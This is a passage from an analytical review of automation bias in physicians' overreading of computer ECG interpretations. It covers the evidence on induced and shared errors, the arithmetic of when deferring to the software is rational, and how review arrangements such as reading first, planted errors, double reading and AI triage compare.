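Researchers can test for anchoring by varying whether readers see the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own judgment, since the evidence is the same either way. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it first. Some of this difference may come from the physicians who judged first, because people tend to defend an answer they have committed to. In an experiment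 summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a person.

Doctors' own doubts give them little warning. A 2018 conference talk on the Brno experiment, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, put the cardiology fellows' accuracy at 84.9% with a right suggestion and 41.7% with a wrong one. Their confidence fell by only about one point on a ten-point scale. (This 43-point gap confirms that Bond and colleagues, too, were comparing wrong suggestions with right ones.)

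Advice can raise confidence in a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, including when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Checking less when the machine is usually right

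The more reliable the software, the less a doctor gains from checking it. Suppose a doctor can spot 90% of false readings of atrial fibrillation by studying each tracing for 30 seconds. If 9% of the readings are wrong, the doctor catches one error in about 12 readings, or six minutes of work. If only 1% are wrong, catching one takes about 111 readings, or 56 minutes.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems. They found that people became complacent about the automation when other tasks competed for their attention, and that practice did not eliminate this complacency. Automation bias affected both experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to how people direct their attention.

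*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) shows how a computer's advice can redirect attention. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students received lists of medicines to prescribe for fictional patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students could look up any of them in a drug reference. The software gave no alerts in some scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in others, and flagged a safe one instead in the rest.

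| Software alerts | Looked up the dangerous medicine | Prescribed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 8.3% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 77.1% |

The students mostly stopped looking up the dangerous medicine when the software was running and had not flagged it. An overreader may likewise stop checking for a long QT interval when the computer measures one but does not list it as a diagnosis.

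Fewer lookups explain only part of the harm. Students prescribed the dangerous medicine more often with wrong alerts than without alerts, both when they did not look it up (83% against 57%) and when they did (46% against 35%). If wrong alerts had reduced lookups but left both error rates at their no-alert levels, we estimate that about 54% of students would have prescribed the medicine, rather than the actual 77%. These comparisons are rough, because students who look things up may differ in other ways from those who do not. But they suggest that the software also affected how carefully students thought about the medicine, whether or not they looked it up.

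### Effort, workload and missing feedback

Readers may agree with a wrong machine because its answer is hard to check. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even in people doing a single task, although the common view was that it arises only when people do several things at once. The single task was typically a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was hard to verify. ECG reading is similar, since P waves can be tiny and a single tracing can rarely disprove an old heart attack. However, only six of the 40 studies were about health care, and few tested whether the errors were significantly more common than in a control group.

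The evidence on workload is mixed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues reporting that automation bias is stronger under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases. But in the first report of the prescribing experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines made the bias worse. Students who missed the dangerous medicine also reported a lower mental load than those who caught it. They may have found the task easy because they skipped the checking, which would make the low load a result of the bias. The field studies of ECGs do not relate missed errors to the length of a doctor's queue, so they can't show how much a lighter workload would help.

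A doctor who misses an error also seldom finds out. A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, for example, can stay in the record long after the visit. Radiologists have a similar problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in lung scans, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found that only 3.8% of patients had another such scan within 30 days.

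This lack of feedback can make a doctor's checking seem much better than it is. Suppose an overreader reviews 1,000 reports of atrial fibrillation, of which 90 are wrong, and corrects 72% of the errors, as the cardiologists did in the study by Anh, Krishnan and Bogun. The overreader catches about 65 and misses 25. If 3.8% of the missed errors come to light, the overreader learns of only one. Knowing of 65 errors caught and one missed, the overreader would conclude that the check catches about 98% of errors.

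### When agreeing is the better bet

A doctor can disagree with the computer and sign its reading anyway even if none of these explanations applies. Suppose the software reports atrial fibrillation and such reports are right 91% of the time, as in the Swedish primary care study for atrial fibrillation and flutter combined. A doctor who judges the rhythm correctly 90% of the time, whether or not atrial fibrillation is present, sees none on the tracing. Assume for now that the doctor's mistakes are independent of the computer's.

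Out of 1,000 such reports, 910 are true and 90 are false. The doctor will miss atrial fibrillation on 91 of the true ones and correctly find none on 81 of the false ones. That makes 172 disagreements, and the computer is right in 91 of them (53%). If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should let the computer's diagnosis stand.

With less accurate software, the doctor should trust their own reading when it differs from the computer's. In the 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, 81% of the ECGs the computer labeled as atrial fibrillation really showed it. Out of 1,000 such reports, the same doctor would disagree with 81 of the 810 true ones and 171 of the 190 false ones, so the computer would be right in only 32% of the disagreements.

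In general, if *m* is the share of the computer's reports of atrial fibrillation that are right and *r* is the doctor's accuracy, then after the doctor sees no atrial fibrillation:

odds that it is present = [*m* / (1 − *m*)] × [(1 − *r*) / *r*]

These odds are better than even whenever *m* is larger than *r*, so a doctor who is less reliable than the printout should keep its diagnosis even after looking carefully and disagreeing.

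With the 91% software, a doctor who follows this rule corrects none of the computer's 90 errors, despite noticing 81 of them. Overruling the computer whenever they disagree would fix those 81 but discard 91 true diagnoses, leaving 100 errors instead of 90. In a field study, this doctor would look the same as one who never checks.

Real doctors can do better by overruling selectively, because some tracings are clearer than others. On a clean tracing with obvious P waves, a doctor might be right 99% of the time. If that doctor disagreed with a printout reporting atrial fibrillation, the ECG would have only a 9% chance of showing it. On a noisy tracing where the doctor is right 70% of the time, the chance would be 81%. But selective overruling requires doctors to know when they are likely to be right, and the Brno fellows' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. A doctor can also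 repeat the ECG or ask a colleague, which is a better response to a 53% chance of atrial fibrillation than signing or deleting the diagnosis.

#### When one mistake is worse than the other

A false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation can lead to needless blood thinners, while a missed one can leave a patient unprotected against stroke. If a false diagnosis is *k* times as bad as a missed one, the doctor should keep the diagnosis when its probability is above *k* / (1 + *k*). The table applies this threshold to the doctor who is right 90% of the time.

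| Worse mistake | Keep the diagnosis if its probability is above | Defer if the computer's reports are right more than |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis, three times as bad | 75% | 96.4% |
| False diagnosis, twice as bad | 67% | 94.7% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 90.0% |
| Missed diagnosis, twice as bad | 33% | 81.8% |
| Missed diagnosis, three times as bad | 25% | 75.0% |

A doctor who considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm should keep even the 81% software's diagnosis, although that diagnosis is probably wrong. The same doctor might reasonably overrule the 91% software for a patient at high risk of bleeding. Some inherited errors may therefore come from caution rather than a failure to notice the problem.

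#### When the doctor and the computer make the same mistakes

The example assumed that the software and the doctor make independent errors, but extra beats and small P waves can mislead both. Suppose the doctor is still right on 90% of the true reports but on only half of the false ones. The doctor will then disagree with 91 true reports and 45 false ones, so the computer will be right in 67% of the disagreements, up from 53% when errors were independent.

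This increase is not certain, because the ECGs that the software reads correctly may also be easier for the doctor. If the doctor disagreed with only 5% of the true reports, the computer would be right in about half of the disagreements. But in both cases the doctor does not object to 45 of the 90 false reports, compared with 9 if the errors were independent.

Shared errors also make agreement less reliable than it seems. If the doctor's and the computer's errors are independent, a diagnosis they agree on is right 98.9% of the time. If the doctor shares half of the computer's false positives, that falls to 94.8%, and the two agree on five times as many wrong diagnoses.

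People make an error called correlation neglect when they treat two opinions based on the same evidence as independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modeled this error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person who counts shared evidence twice can make worse decisions with an informative recommendation than with none. When the overlap in evidence is large, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with the AI's help.

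There is some evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI advice, attributes this finding to Agarwal and colleagues. But the radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The cardiologists tested by Milliken and colleagues did much the same, since they would have scored higher by signing the printout unchanged. The same doctors can both accept too many of a computer's mistakes and reject too many of its right answers.

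### What happens as the software improves?

Suppose the doctor stays right 90% of the time while the software gets better. The table shows what happens for every 1,000 reports of atrial fibrillation, again assuming independent errors.

| Computer's reports that are right | Disagreements | Computer right in those disagreements | Errors left if the doctor always overrules | Errors left if the doctor always defers |
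|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 340 | 21% | 100 | 300 |
| 81% | 252 | 32% | 100 | 190 |
| 91% | 172 | 53% | 100 | 90 |
| 95% | 140 | 68% | 100 | 50 |
| 99% | 108 | 92% | 100 | 10 |

A doctor who always overrules the software leaves 100 errors in every row, because the final report is then the doctor's own reading. Once the software is more than 90% accurate, always overruling it makes the report worse on average. As the software improves, the doctor should overrule it less often, and only on tracings clear enough to justify unusual confidence. This follows arithmetically for any reviewer whose skill and weighting of errors match the assumptions.

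The remaining errors may also be the ones the reviewer is least able to see. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible because manufacturers are more likely to hear about, and so fix, mistakes that doctors notice. Similarly, neural networks trained on signed reports, like the one at the Mayo Clinic, learn to avoid the errors that doctors corrected but may reproduce the ones they left in.

Suppose an old program makes 100 errors, of which doctors can see 60. A new version removes 50 of the visible errors and 10 of the hidden ones. Of the 40 that remain, doctors can see only 10, so the highest possible correction rate falls from 60% to 25%. Patients are still better off, because the errors doctors cannot see have fallen from 40 to 30.

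But better software might instead leave errors that are easier for doctors to catch, such as mistakes caused by pacemaker spikes or interference that a person recognizes at once. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the share of the AI's information that the human already has stays about the same as the AI improves, so growing overlap is not inevitable. Researchers could test the conjecture that overlap grows by collecting the ECGs that an old and a new program got wrong and having doctors read them without the printouts. If the conjecture is right, doctors will misread a larger share of the new program's errors than of the old program's.

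Reviewers' skill may also change. Amin and colleagues conclude that if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the best choice, but that human learning can postpone this.

### Can doctors learn from outcomes that a machine is wrong?

If missing feedback is part of the problem, doctors who see the result of every decision should learn to distrust a bad machine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026). Physicians imagined treating 60 patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

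The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers measured effectiveness as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, so the right answers were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

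| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

After 60 patients, the physicians in both experiments still believed that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" group. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their judgment of this AI's reliability predicted how much of the drug they gave.

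The physicians had less evidence against the labels than this suggests. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Suppose a physician began 90% sure that the labels were right, and took them to mean that 80% of one group and 50% of the other would recover with the drug. After seeing 70% of the treated patients in each group recover, a perfectly logical physician would still be about 52% sure, and would expect a gap of about 15 points between the groups. That is close to the 18.5 points the real physicians reported. Someone who trusted the labels less at the start, or expected a larger difference, should have stopped believing the labels sooner.

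The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because a typical physician saw about 25 untreated patients, who recovered just as often as the treated ones. But the physicians may have misunderstood the scale. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. If many physicians reported that percentage, they did not subtract the patients who would have recovered without treatment. This would not explain why they rated the two groups differently.

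The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, they withheld the drug from only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they rarely saw what happened to this group without it. A doctor who prescribes blood thinners after a false reading of atrial fibrillation has the same problem, because if the patient doesn't have a stroke, the treatment seems to be working.

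Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI worked, and doctors usually have good reason to follow established classifications. The researchers recruited them through an online survey service and took their word that they were doctors. Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or one that saw a human expert's labels, so the results do not show that an AI's label is harder to unlearn than a person's.

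### How could researchers tell bias from sensible deference?

The biased doctor and the sensible one may sign the same final report, so the report alone can't show whether a doctor relied too much on the software. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes looking only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The right level of reliance is the share of those cases in which an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose the AI's answer. For the doctor who is right 90% of the time and equally sure about every tracing, that share is 100% with the software that is right 91% of the time and zero with the software that is right 81% of the time. To compare real doctors with this standard, researchers have to record each doctor's reading before the doctor sees the printout.

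Doctors should also overrule the computer more readily on diagnoses it often gets wrong. In the Swedish study, 34% of the computer's reports of atrial flutter were wrong, compared with 7% for atrial fibrillation. If doctors who know these rates accept both diagnoses equally often on equally clear tracings, they are not taking the software's reliability into account.

Researchers could also ask doctors to mark any P waves before naming the rhythm, and randomize whether they see the printout. A doctor who marks P waves but keeps the computer's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation has noticed the conflict and deferred to the computer. If doctors mark fewer P waves when they can see that diagnosis, the printout is impairing their reading of the tracing.

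The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in its first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may simply have become more trusting. If they had learned, they should have gone on rejecting the false flags. If they had become more trusting, they would have accepted more false flags as well as more true ones. Experts could find out which happened by rereading a sample of the accepted scans from each year without seeing the flags.

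The prescribing experiment gives some evidence of bias that rational deference cannot easily explain. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts could be wrong and that they should believe the drug reference if the two conflicted. Yet 46% of the students who opened the reference for a wrongly flagged medicine still followed the alert. Some may have misread it, as students sometimes did without any alerts.

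## Which ways of arranging review catch more errors?

None of the studies below tested a change in how cardiologists review computer ECG readings in routine work. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, or from experiments in which doctors read a fixed set of cases. Hiding the computer's answer until the doctor has read the ECG probably prevents a few errors that the answer would have caused, but also loses some of the benefit of correct advice. The largest studies instead tested letting AI decide which cases people need to read.

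### Reading the ECG before the printout

In this arrangement, the doctor writes down an interpretation before seeing the computer's, and can then revise it. This order could reduce induced errors, because no printed diagnosis influences the doctor's initial search of the tracing, but it can't prevent shared errors.

Some ECG teachers already recommend reading the tracing before looking at the software's interpretation. Smith, in *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, describes a patient whose rhythm the software labeled sinus on two consecutive ECGs. Both labels were wrong. The second ECG probably showed atrial fibrillation, but an overreading physician had already signed it as sinus rhythm. Ken Grauer, commenting on the case, advises doctors to spend the first three to five seconds looking for an upright P wave before every QRS complex in lead II. One case can't show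 that the overreader would have done better without seeing the software's interpretation.

Grauer had tested a version of this arrangement in the 1989 family practice study. Besides the two experts, two primary care physicians read the 115 ECGs before seeing the computer's analysis. After seeing it, the physicians revised 103 of their 230 readings (45%), making 132 changes, 90% of which brought them closer to the computer. Half of the changes brought them closer to the experts and 17% took them further away, while the effect of the rest was unclear. Judged against the experts, who often disagreed with each other, there were about three helpful changes for every harmful one.

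The study also offers weak evidence that reading the ECG before seeing the computer's interpretation may help physicians catch what the computer misses. The computer gave no strong indication of an acute heart attack on three of the eight ECGs that showed one, but Grauer and colleagues report that the primary care physicians did not overlook any of the eight. After seeing the printouts, the physicians deleted a "possible" acute heart attack twice, and we don't know whether they were right to. All of them read the ECGs first, so the study cannot show whether the order mattered.

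*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's findings alongside the X-ray, while the other eight had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that experts were most likely to agree about.

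| | AI shown with the X-ray | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading first seems to have made the radiologists rely less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The 4-point gain is small enough to be due to chance. If both differences are real, reading first raises average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. At the Swedish software's 9% error rate, reading first would lower average accuracy by about 1.5 points.

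The radiologists who read first rarely changed their minds, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A hospital that adopted this order might therefore do better to send disagreements to a second doctor automatically than to let the first doctor settle them.

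In a larger trial, the order made little difference overall. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose using a customized version of the language model GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and physicians without AI scored 75%. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The published scores do not separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

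The trial also had a problem particular to language models. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis, which was supposed to be independent. An ECG program avoids this problem because it reads the tracing before any doctor does.

Making an independent judgment some time before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect reviewers from accepting its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong AI estimate. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts had probably forgotten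 their first answers by the second session, so this is a weaker test than one in which they write down an answer just before seeing the AI's. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary variation between two attempts at a difficult estimate.

It is uncertain how much the order affects reading time. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes per X-ray in either order. For lung scans, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* that consulting the AI after an unaided reading adds 78 seconds per case, while showing its marks from the start saves 11 seconds. Neither figure is statistically significant, and each comes from at most three studies. An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, found two studies that compared the orders directly. Radiologists detected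 about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when the AI came second, but the review still called simultaneous display more practical because it saves time.

Reading first would also let a hospital use the stored first readings to count its induced errors. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the story consulted it only after making an independent assessment.

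An archive system could easily hide the computer's statements until the cardiologist has entered a rhythm. Hiding them is harder at the bedside, where the machine prints them on the same page as the tracing.

### Showing evidence or confidence

A printed "atrial fibrillation" gives the doctor a conclusion but no help in checking it. The software could instead mark the part of the tracing that matters, give its measurements, or state how confident it is. Each might reduce induced errors by making the machine's answer easier to question. (Listing several diagnoses, as in the Brno experiment, has the same aim.)

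In a 2025 study in Würzburg, Grundgeiger and colleagues showed physicians some ECGs alone, some with a written diagnosis, and some with the relevant segments highlighted but no diagnosis.

| | ECG alone | Segments marked | Diagnosis written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |

The markings changed where the physicians looked, but the 10-point rise in their scores could be due to chance. The written diagnosis raised scores by 24 points without changing the share of time physicians spent on the evidence. We would expect this if many physicians took the answer on trust, although some may have looked at the same segments and understood them better.

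The markings and diagnoses were always correct, so the study doesn't show how either would affect whether physicians catch errors. If software mistook extra beats for atrial fibrillation, its markings might highlight the uneven beats and draw attention away from the small P waves between them. Many of the physicians found even correct markings distracting and hard to ignore, and 14 of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis.

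When a machine prints measurements without a diagnosis, a doctor has to notice that a number is abnormal, and the evidence on unflagged long QT intervals suggests that doctors often don't.

The main test of displayed confidence on ECGs is hard to interpret. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and ambulance staff, whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI. Most ECGs carried an invented "certainty index" for a STEMI of low (0–20%), medium (30–60%) or high (80–100%).

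By the researchers' own counts, clinicians were right less often with an index (1,868 of 2,535 readings, or 74%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79%), although the researchers concluded that an index improved accuracy. Their odds ratios for each index level imply accuracy of about 81% with a low index, 75% with a medium one and 65% with a high one.

This may not be automation bias, because the ECGs with a high index may have been harder. The number of readings at each level is almost exactly what we would see if all 91 clinicians saw the same eight ECGs without an index, nine with a low one, ten with a medium one and nine with a high one. Automation bias would also fit the result, since only 12 of the 36 ECGs met the criteria for a STEMI, so a high index would usually have been wrong and a low one usually right. But clinicians did no better with a correct index than with an incorrect one,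 which is hard to explain if the index was swaying them.

The veterinary experiment gives better evidence about labels. The radiologists saw the AI's confidence in every finding, and a red flag if it was 60% or more. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings with 60% to 65% confidence, but only 20% of those with 55% to 59%. Those who read the images before seeing the AI's output reported 40% and 25%. A few points of confidence can't justify a jump from 20% to 48%, so the flag itself probably had a large effect. Showing only the number might therefore reduce anchoring, but Fogliato and colleagues did not test this.

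### A second independent reading

Two doctors could read each ECG separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If at least one of the first two doesn't see the printout, this can expose errors the printout induced in the other. It can also expose some shared errors, because two doctors won't always misread the same difficult ECG.

In the earlier example, a reviewer with the printout lets 25 of 100 machine errors through, including 15 that unaided doctors would also make. A second reader without the printout would disagree with the first on the 10 errors the printout induced, and the third reader could then correct them. The first two would agree on the other 15 if the same ECGs mislead both. If the second reader also sees the printout, both may accept some of the 10 as well.

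The order of review also matters. In the 2005 study at NewYork-Presbyterian, a second cardiologist looked only at readings the first had disputed. A second reviewer used this way can restore a correct computer reading that the first wrongly disputed, but can't catch a computer error that the first missed.

Independent double reading at least doubles the work, and each disagreement sent to a third reader adds more. The 1989 experts differed in some way on 78% of ECGs, so a hospital that sent every difference to a third reader would need about 2.8 readings per ECG. On the narrower question of atrial fibrillation, the two British cardiologists disagreed on 14% of handheld recordings, which would mean about 2.1 readings per recording. Most of the 1989 disagreements had little clinical importance, so it would be sensible to refer only those that could change treatment.

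Reading without another person's marks can also be slower. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, from a British lung cancer screening trial, four radiologists read some scans independently and others with a radiographer's marks in view. One radiologist took about the same time either way, and the other three took between 19% and 44% longer when reading independently.

The second reader could be another program. In the atrial fibrillation study by Smith and colleagues, about 50 of 500 signed reports were still wrong after physicians had reviewed the conventional program's readings, and the neural network was wrong on about 44. A third reader could check only the ECGs where the network and the signed report disagreed about atrial fibrillation. If the network's errors were independent of the errors in the signed reports, the third reader would check about 84 ECGs and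 could find 45 of the 50 errors, compared with about eight from rereading 84 at random.

Errors are seldom fully independent, but the published figures limit how much they could have overlapped. In the worst case, the third reader would review 50 ECGs and could find 28 errors. The sample left out any atrial fibrillation that both programs had missed, and this method would not find those cases unless the physician had reported them. A network trained on signed reports, like the Mayo Clinic's, would also be a poor choice because it may share the overreaders' errors.

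No hospital is known to have measured what such a comparison adds to the overread, although doing so seems easy. The network could run on archived ECGs overnight without slowing anyone's reading.

### Planted errors and blind rereading

Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to test whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly test cardiologists by adding old ECGs with known wrong readings to their queues. The system would tell the cardiologist that each one was a test after they signed it, and would keep it out of any patient's record.

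This measures each reviewer's correction rate and gives overreaders feedback they otherwise lack. It doesn't correct errors by itself, and it is unknown whether the feedback would make overreaders catch more.

Planted errors can reveal how much reviewers' accuracy falls when the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists the mammogram test mentioned earlier, in which 12 of the 40 AI suggestions were wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

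The two groups' accuracy differed by less than 3 points when the AI was right and by almost 26 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 91% of the time, their overall accuracy would differ by less than 5 points. A department that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss that one group was much better at catching the AI's mistakes.

In an ECG department, the planted readings should be real software mistakes and turn up rarely, to avoid the problems of the laboratory experiments. With 100 planted errors among 10,000 ECGs in a year, a reviewer who caught 72 would have a true correction rate of roughly 63% to 81%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses half, but not to rank colleagues who are all fairly good. The queue should also contain old ECGs with correct readings, or a doctor who rejects everything will score well.

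Planted errors only test for mistakes the hospital already knows about. Blind rereading of unchanged reports, as proposed earlier for Cedars-Sinai, can find other mistakes, and the hospital can then amend any report that turns out to be wrong. But most of the reports in the sample will be correct. If 5% of unchanged reports contain an error, experts have to reread 20 on average to find one.

### Leaving some cases to the machine

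Reviewers could also read fewer cases and give each one more attention. If a department let software report 40% of its ECGs alone, its cardiologists could spend 50 seconds instead of 30 on each of the others without working longer. This could reduce errors that come from haste, but any error in the unreviewed group would reach the record.

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, a study known as DRAI MARTINI. Normally, a technician goes through the whole recording from a wearable heart monitor with conventional software and selects episodes for a physician to review. The researchers compared the selections of 167 technicians with those of an AI working alone, using recordings from 14,606 American patients who had worn a monitor for an average of two weeks. Panels of doctors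 judged a sample of the episodes without knowing how each had been chosen.

| | AI alone | Technician with conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Critical rhythm problems detected | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Patients with a missed critical problem, per 1,000 | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

The technicians were reviewing the output of conventional software, and they still left many more omissions than the AI did alone. We can't tell from the study how many the conventional software would have missed without them, or how the AI would have done with a technician's help. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

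The study counted only problems that the AI or the technician found, so it left out any that both missed. If their misses were independent, the figures imply that fewer than one problem per 1,000 patients was missed by both. The true number could be higher, because some episodes may be hard for anyone to recognize. But these problems would add equally to the AI's and the technicians' misses, so including them could not put the technicians ahead.

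A physician still has to confirm the episodes the AI selects, and the false alarms make this harder. The panels confirmed only 27% of the AI's reports of a dangerous fast rhythm from the ventricles lasting at least ten seconds, compared with 68% of the technicians' reports. Johnson and colleagues did not test how many of these false alarms physicians would reject in practice.

The best evidence on patients' outcomes comes from mammography. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

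*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, either because screening missed them or because they were not yet visible. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI.

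Every mammogram in MASAI still had a human reader, so the trial supports reserving the second reader for high-risk cases but doesn't support removing the only reader. The closest equivalent for ECGs would be one overread for every recording and a second, independent one for those most likely to contain an error. England has begun a larger study of AI in breast screening, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

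#### Do confident errors escape?

One objection to unreviewed reporting is that software can be wrong even when its confidence is high, as with the ECGs labeled normal in patients with a blocked artery. If a hospital releases the highest-confidence readings without review, nobody will check them for such errors.

Part of the reply is that reviewers miss many of these mistakes too and change some correct readings to wrong ones. As an earlier example showed, review can add more errors than it removes when the software is wrong only 1% of the time. A reviewer who corrects 75% of those errors cancels out the benefit by wrongly changing about 0.8% of the correct readings. In the study by Smith and colleagues, physicians wrongly changed about 3% of the correct readings for atrial fibrillation.

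This calculation weights all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. A hospital might accept ten misworded reports to avoid missing one blocked artery. So releasing readings without review needs a separate justification for each diagnosis, including a limit on dangerous errors.

Random audits can check that limit, but they need to be large to detect rare errors. If experts blindly reread 3,000 released ECGs and found no dangerous mistake, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. At 30 seconds each, this would take 25 hours. The audit would also miss errors that experts can't see on the tracing, so the hospital would need to check what happened to the patients too. Another obstacle in the United States is that Medicare covers only interpretations made by a physician.

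### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Error it could reduce | Strength of evidence | Cost | Tested on ECG overreading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads first, then sees the printout | Induced | Weak: a small, uncertain gain when the AI was wrong and a small loss when it was right | From no extra time to about a minute per case; doctors reject more correct advice | No; the 1989 study had no group that saw the printout from the start |
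| Marked evidence in place of a diagnosis | Induced | Very weak: one small ECG experiment, with correct markings only | Doctors lose the benefit of a correct diagnosis | No |
| Confidence shown with the diagnosis | Induced | Weak: the one ECG experiment has contradictory results | Little time; a high figure may mislead | No |
| Two independent readings and a third to settle disagreements | Induced, and some shared | Indirect: follows from how often readers differ | At least twice the reading time | No |
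| Second program to find disputed reports | Induced and shared, and errors the reviewer added | Indirect: a calculation from one study of atrial fibrillation | A third reader for perhaps 10% to 20% of reports of atrial fibrillation | No |
| Planted errors | None directly; measures each reviewer's correction rate | Moderate as a measurement, from mammography; unknown as a way to improve reviewers | About 1% more ECGs to read | No |
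| Blind rereading of unchanged reports | Any that experts can see, but only in the sample | Established as a research method; no trial as a routine | About 20 rereadings per error found, if 5% are wrong | No |
| AI decides which cases get one reader or two | Omissions, and errors caused by haste | Strong in mammography, from a large randomized trial | Less reading overall; some cases lose their second reader | No |
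| AI reports some cases without review | Errors caused by haste, and those the reviewer would add | Moderate: a large comparison on ambulatory ECGs, where physicians still confirm what the AI selects | Errors in unreviewed cases escape; more false alarms | No |

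## Do the findings hold for human review of other AI outputs?

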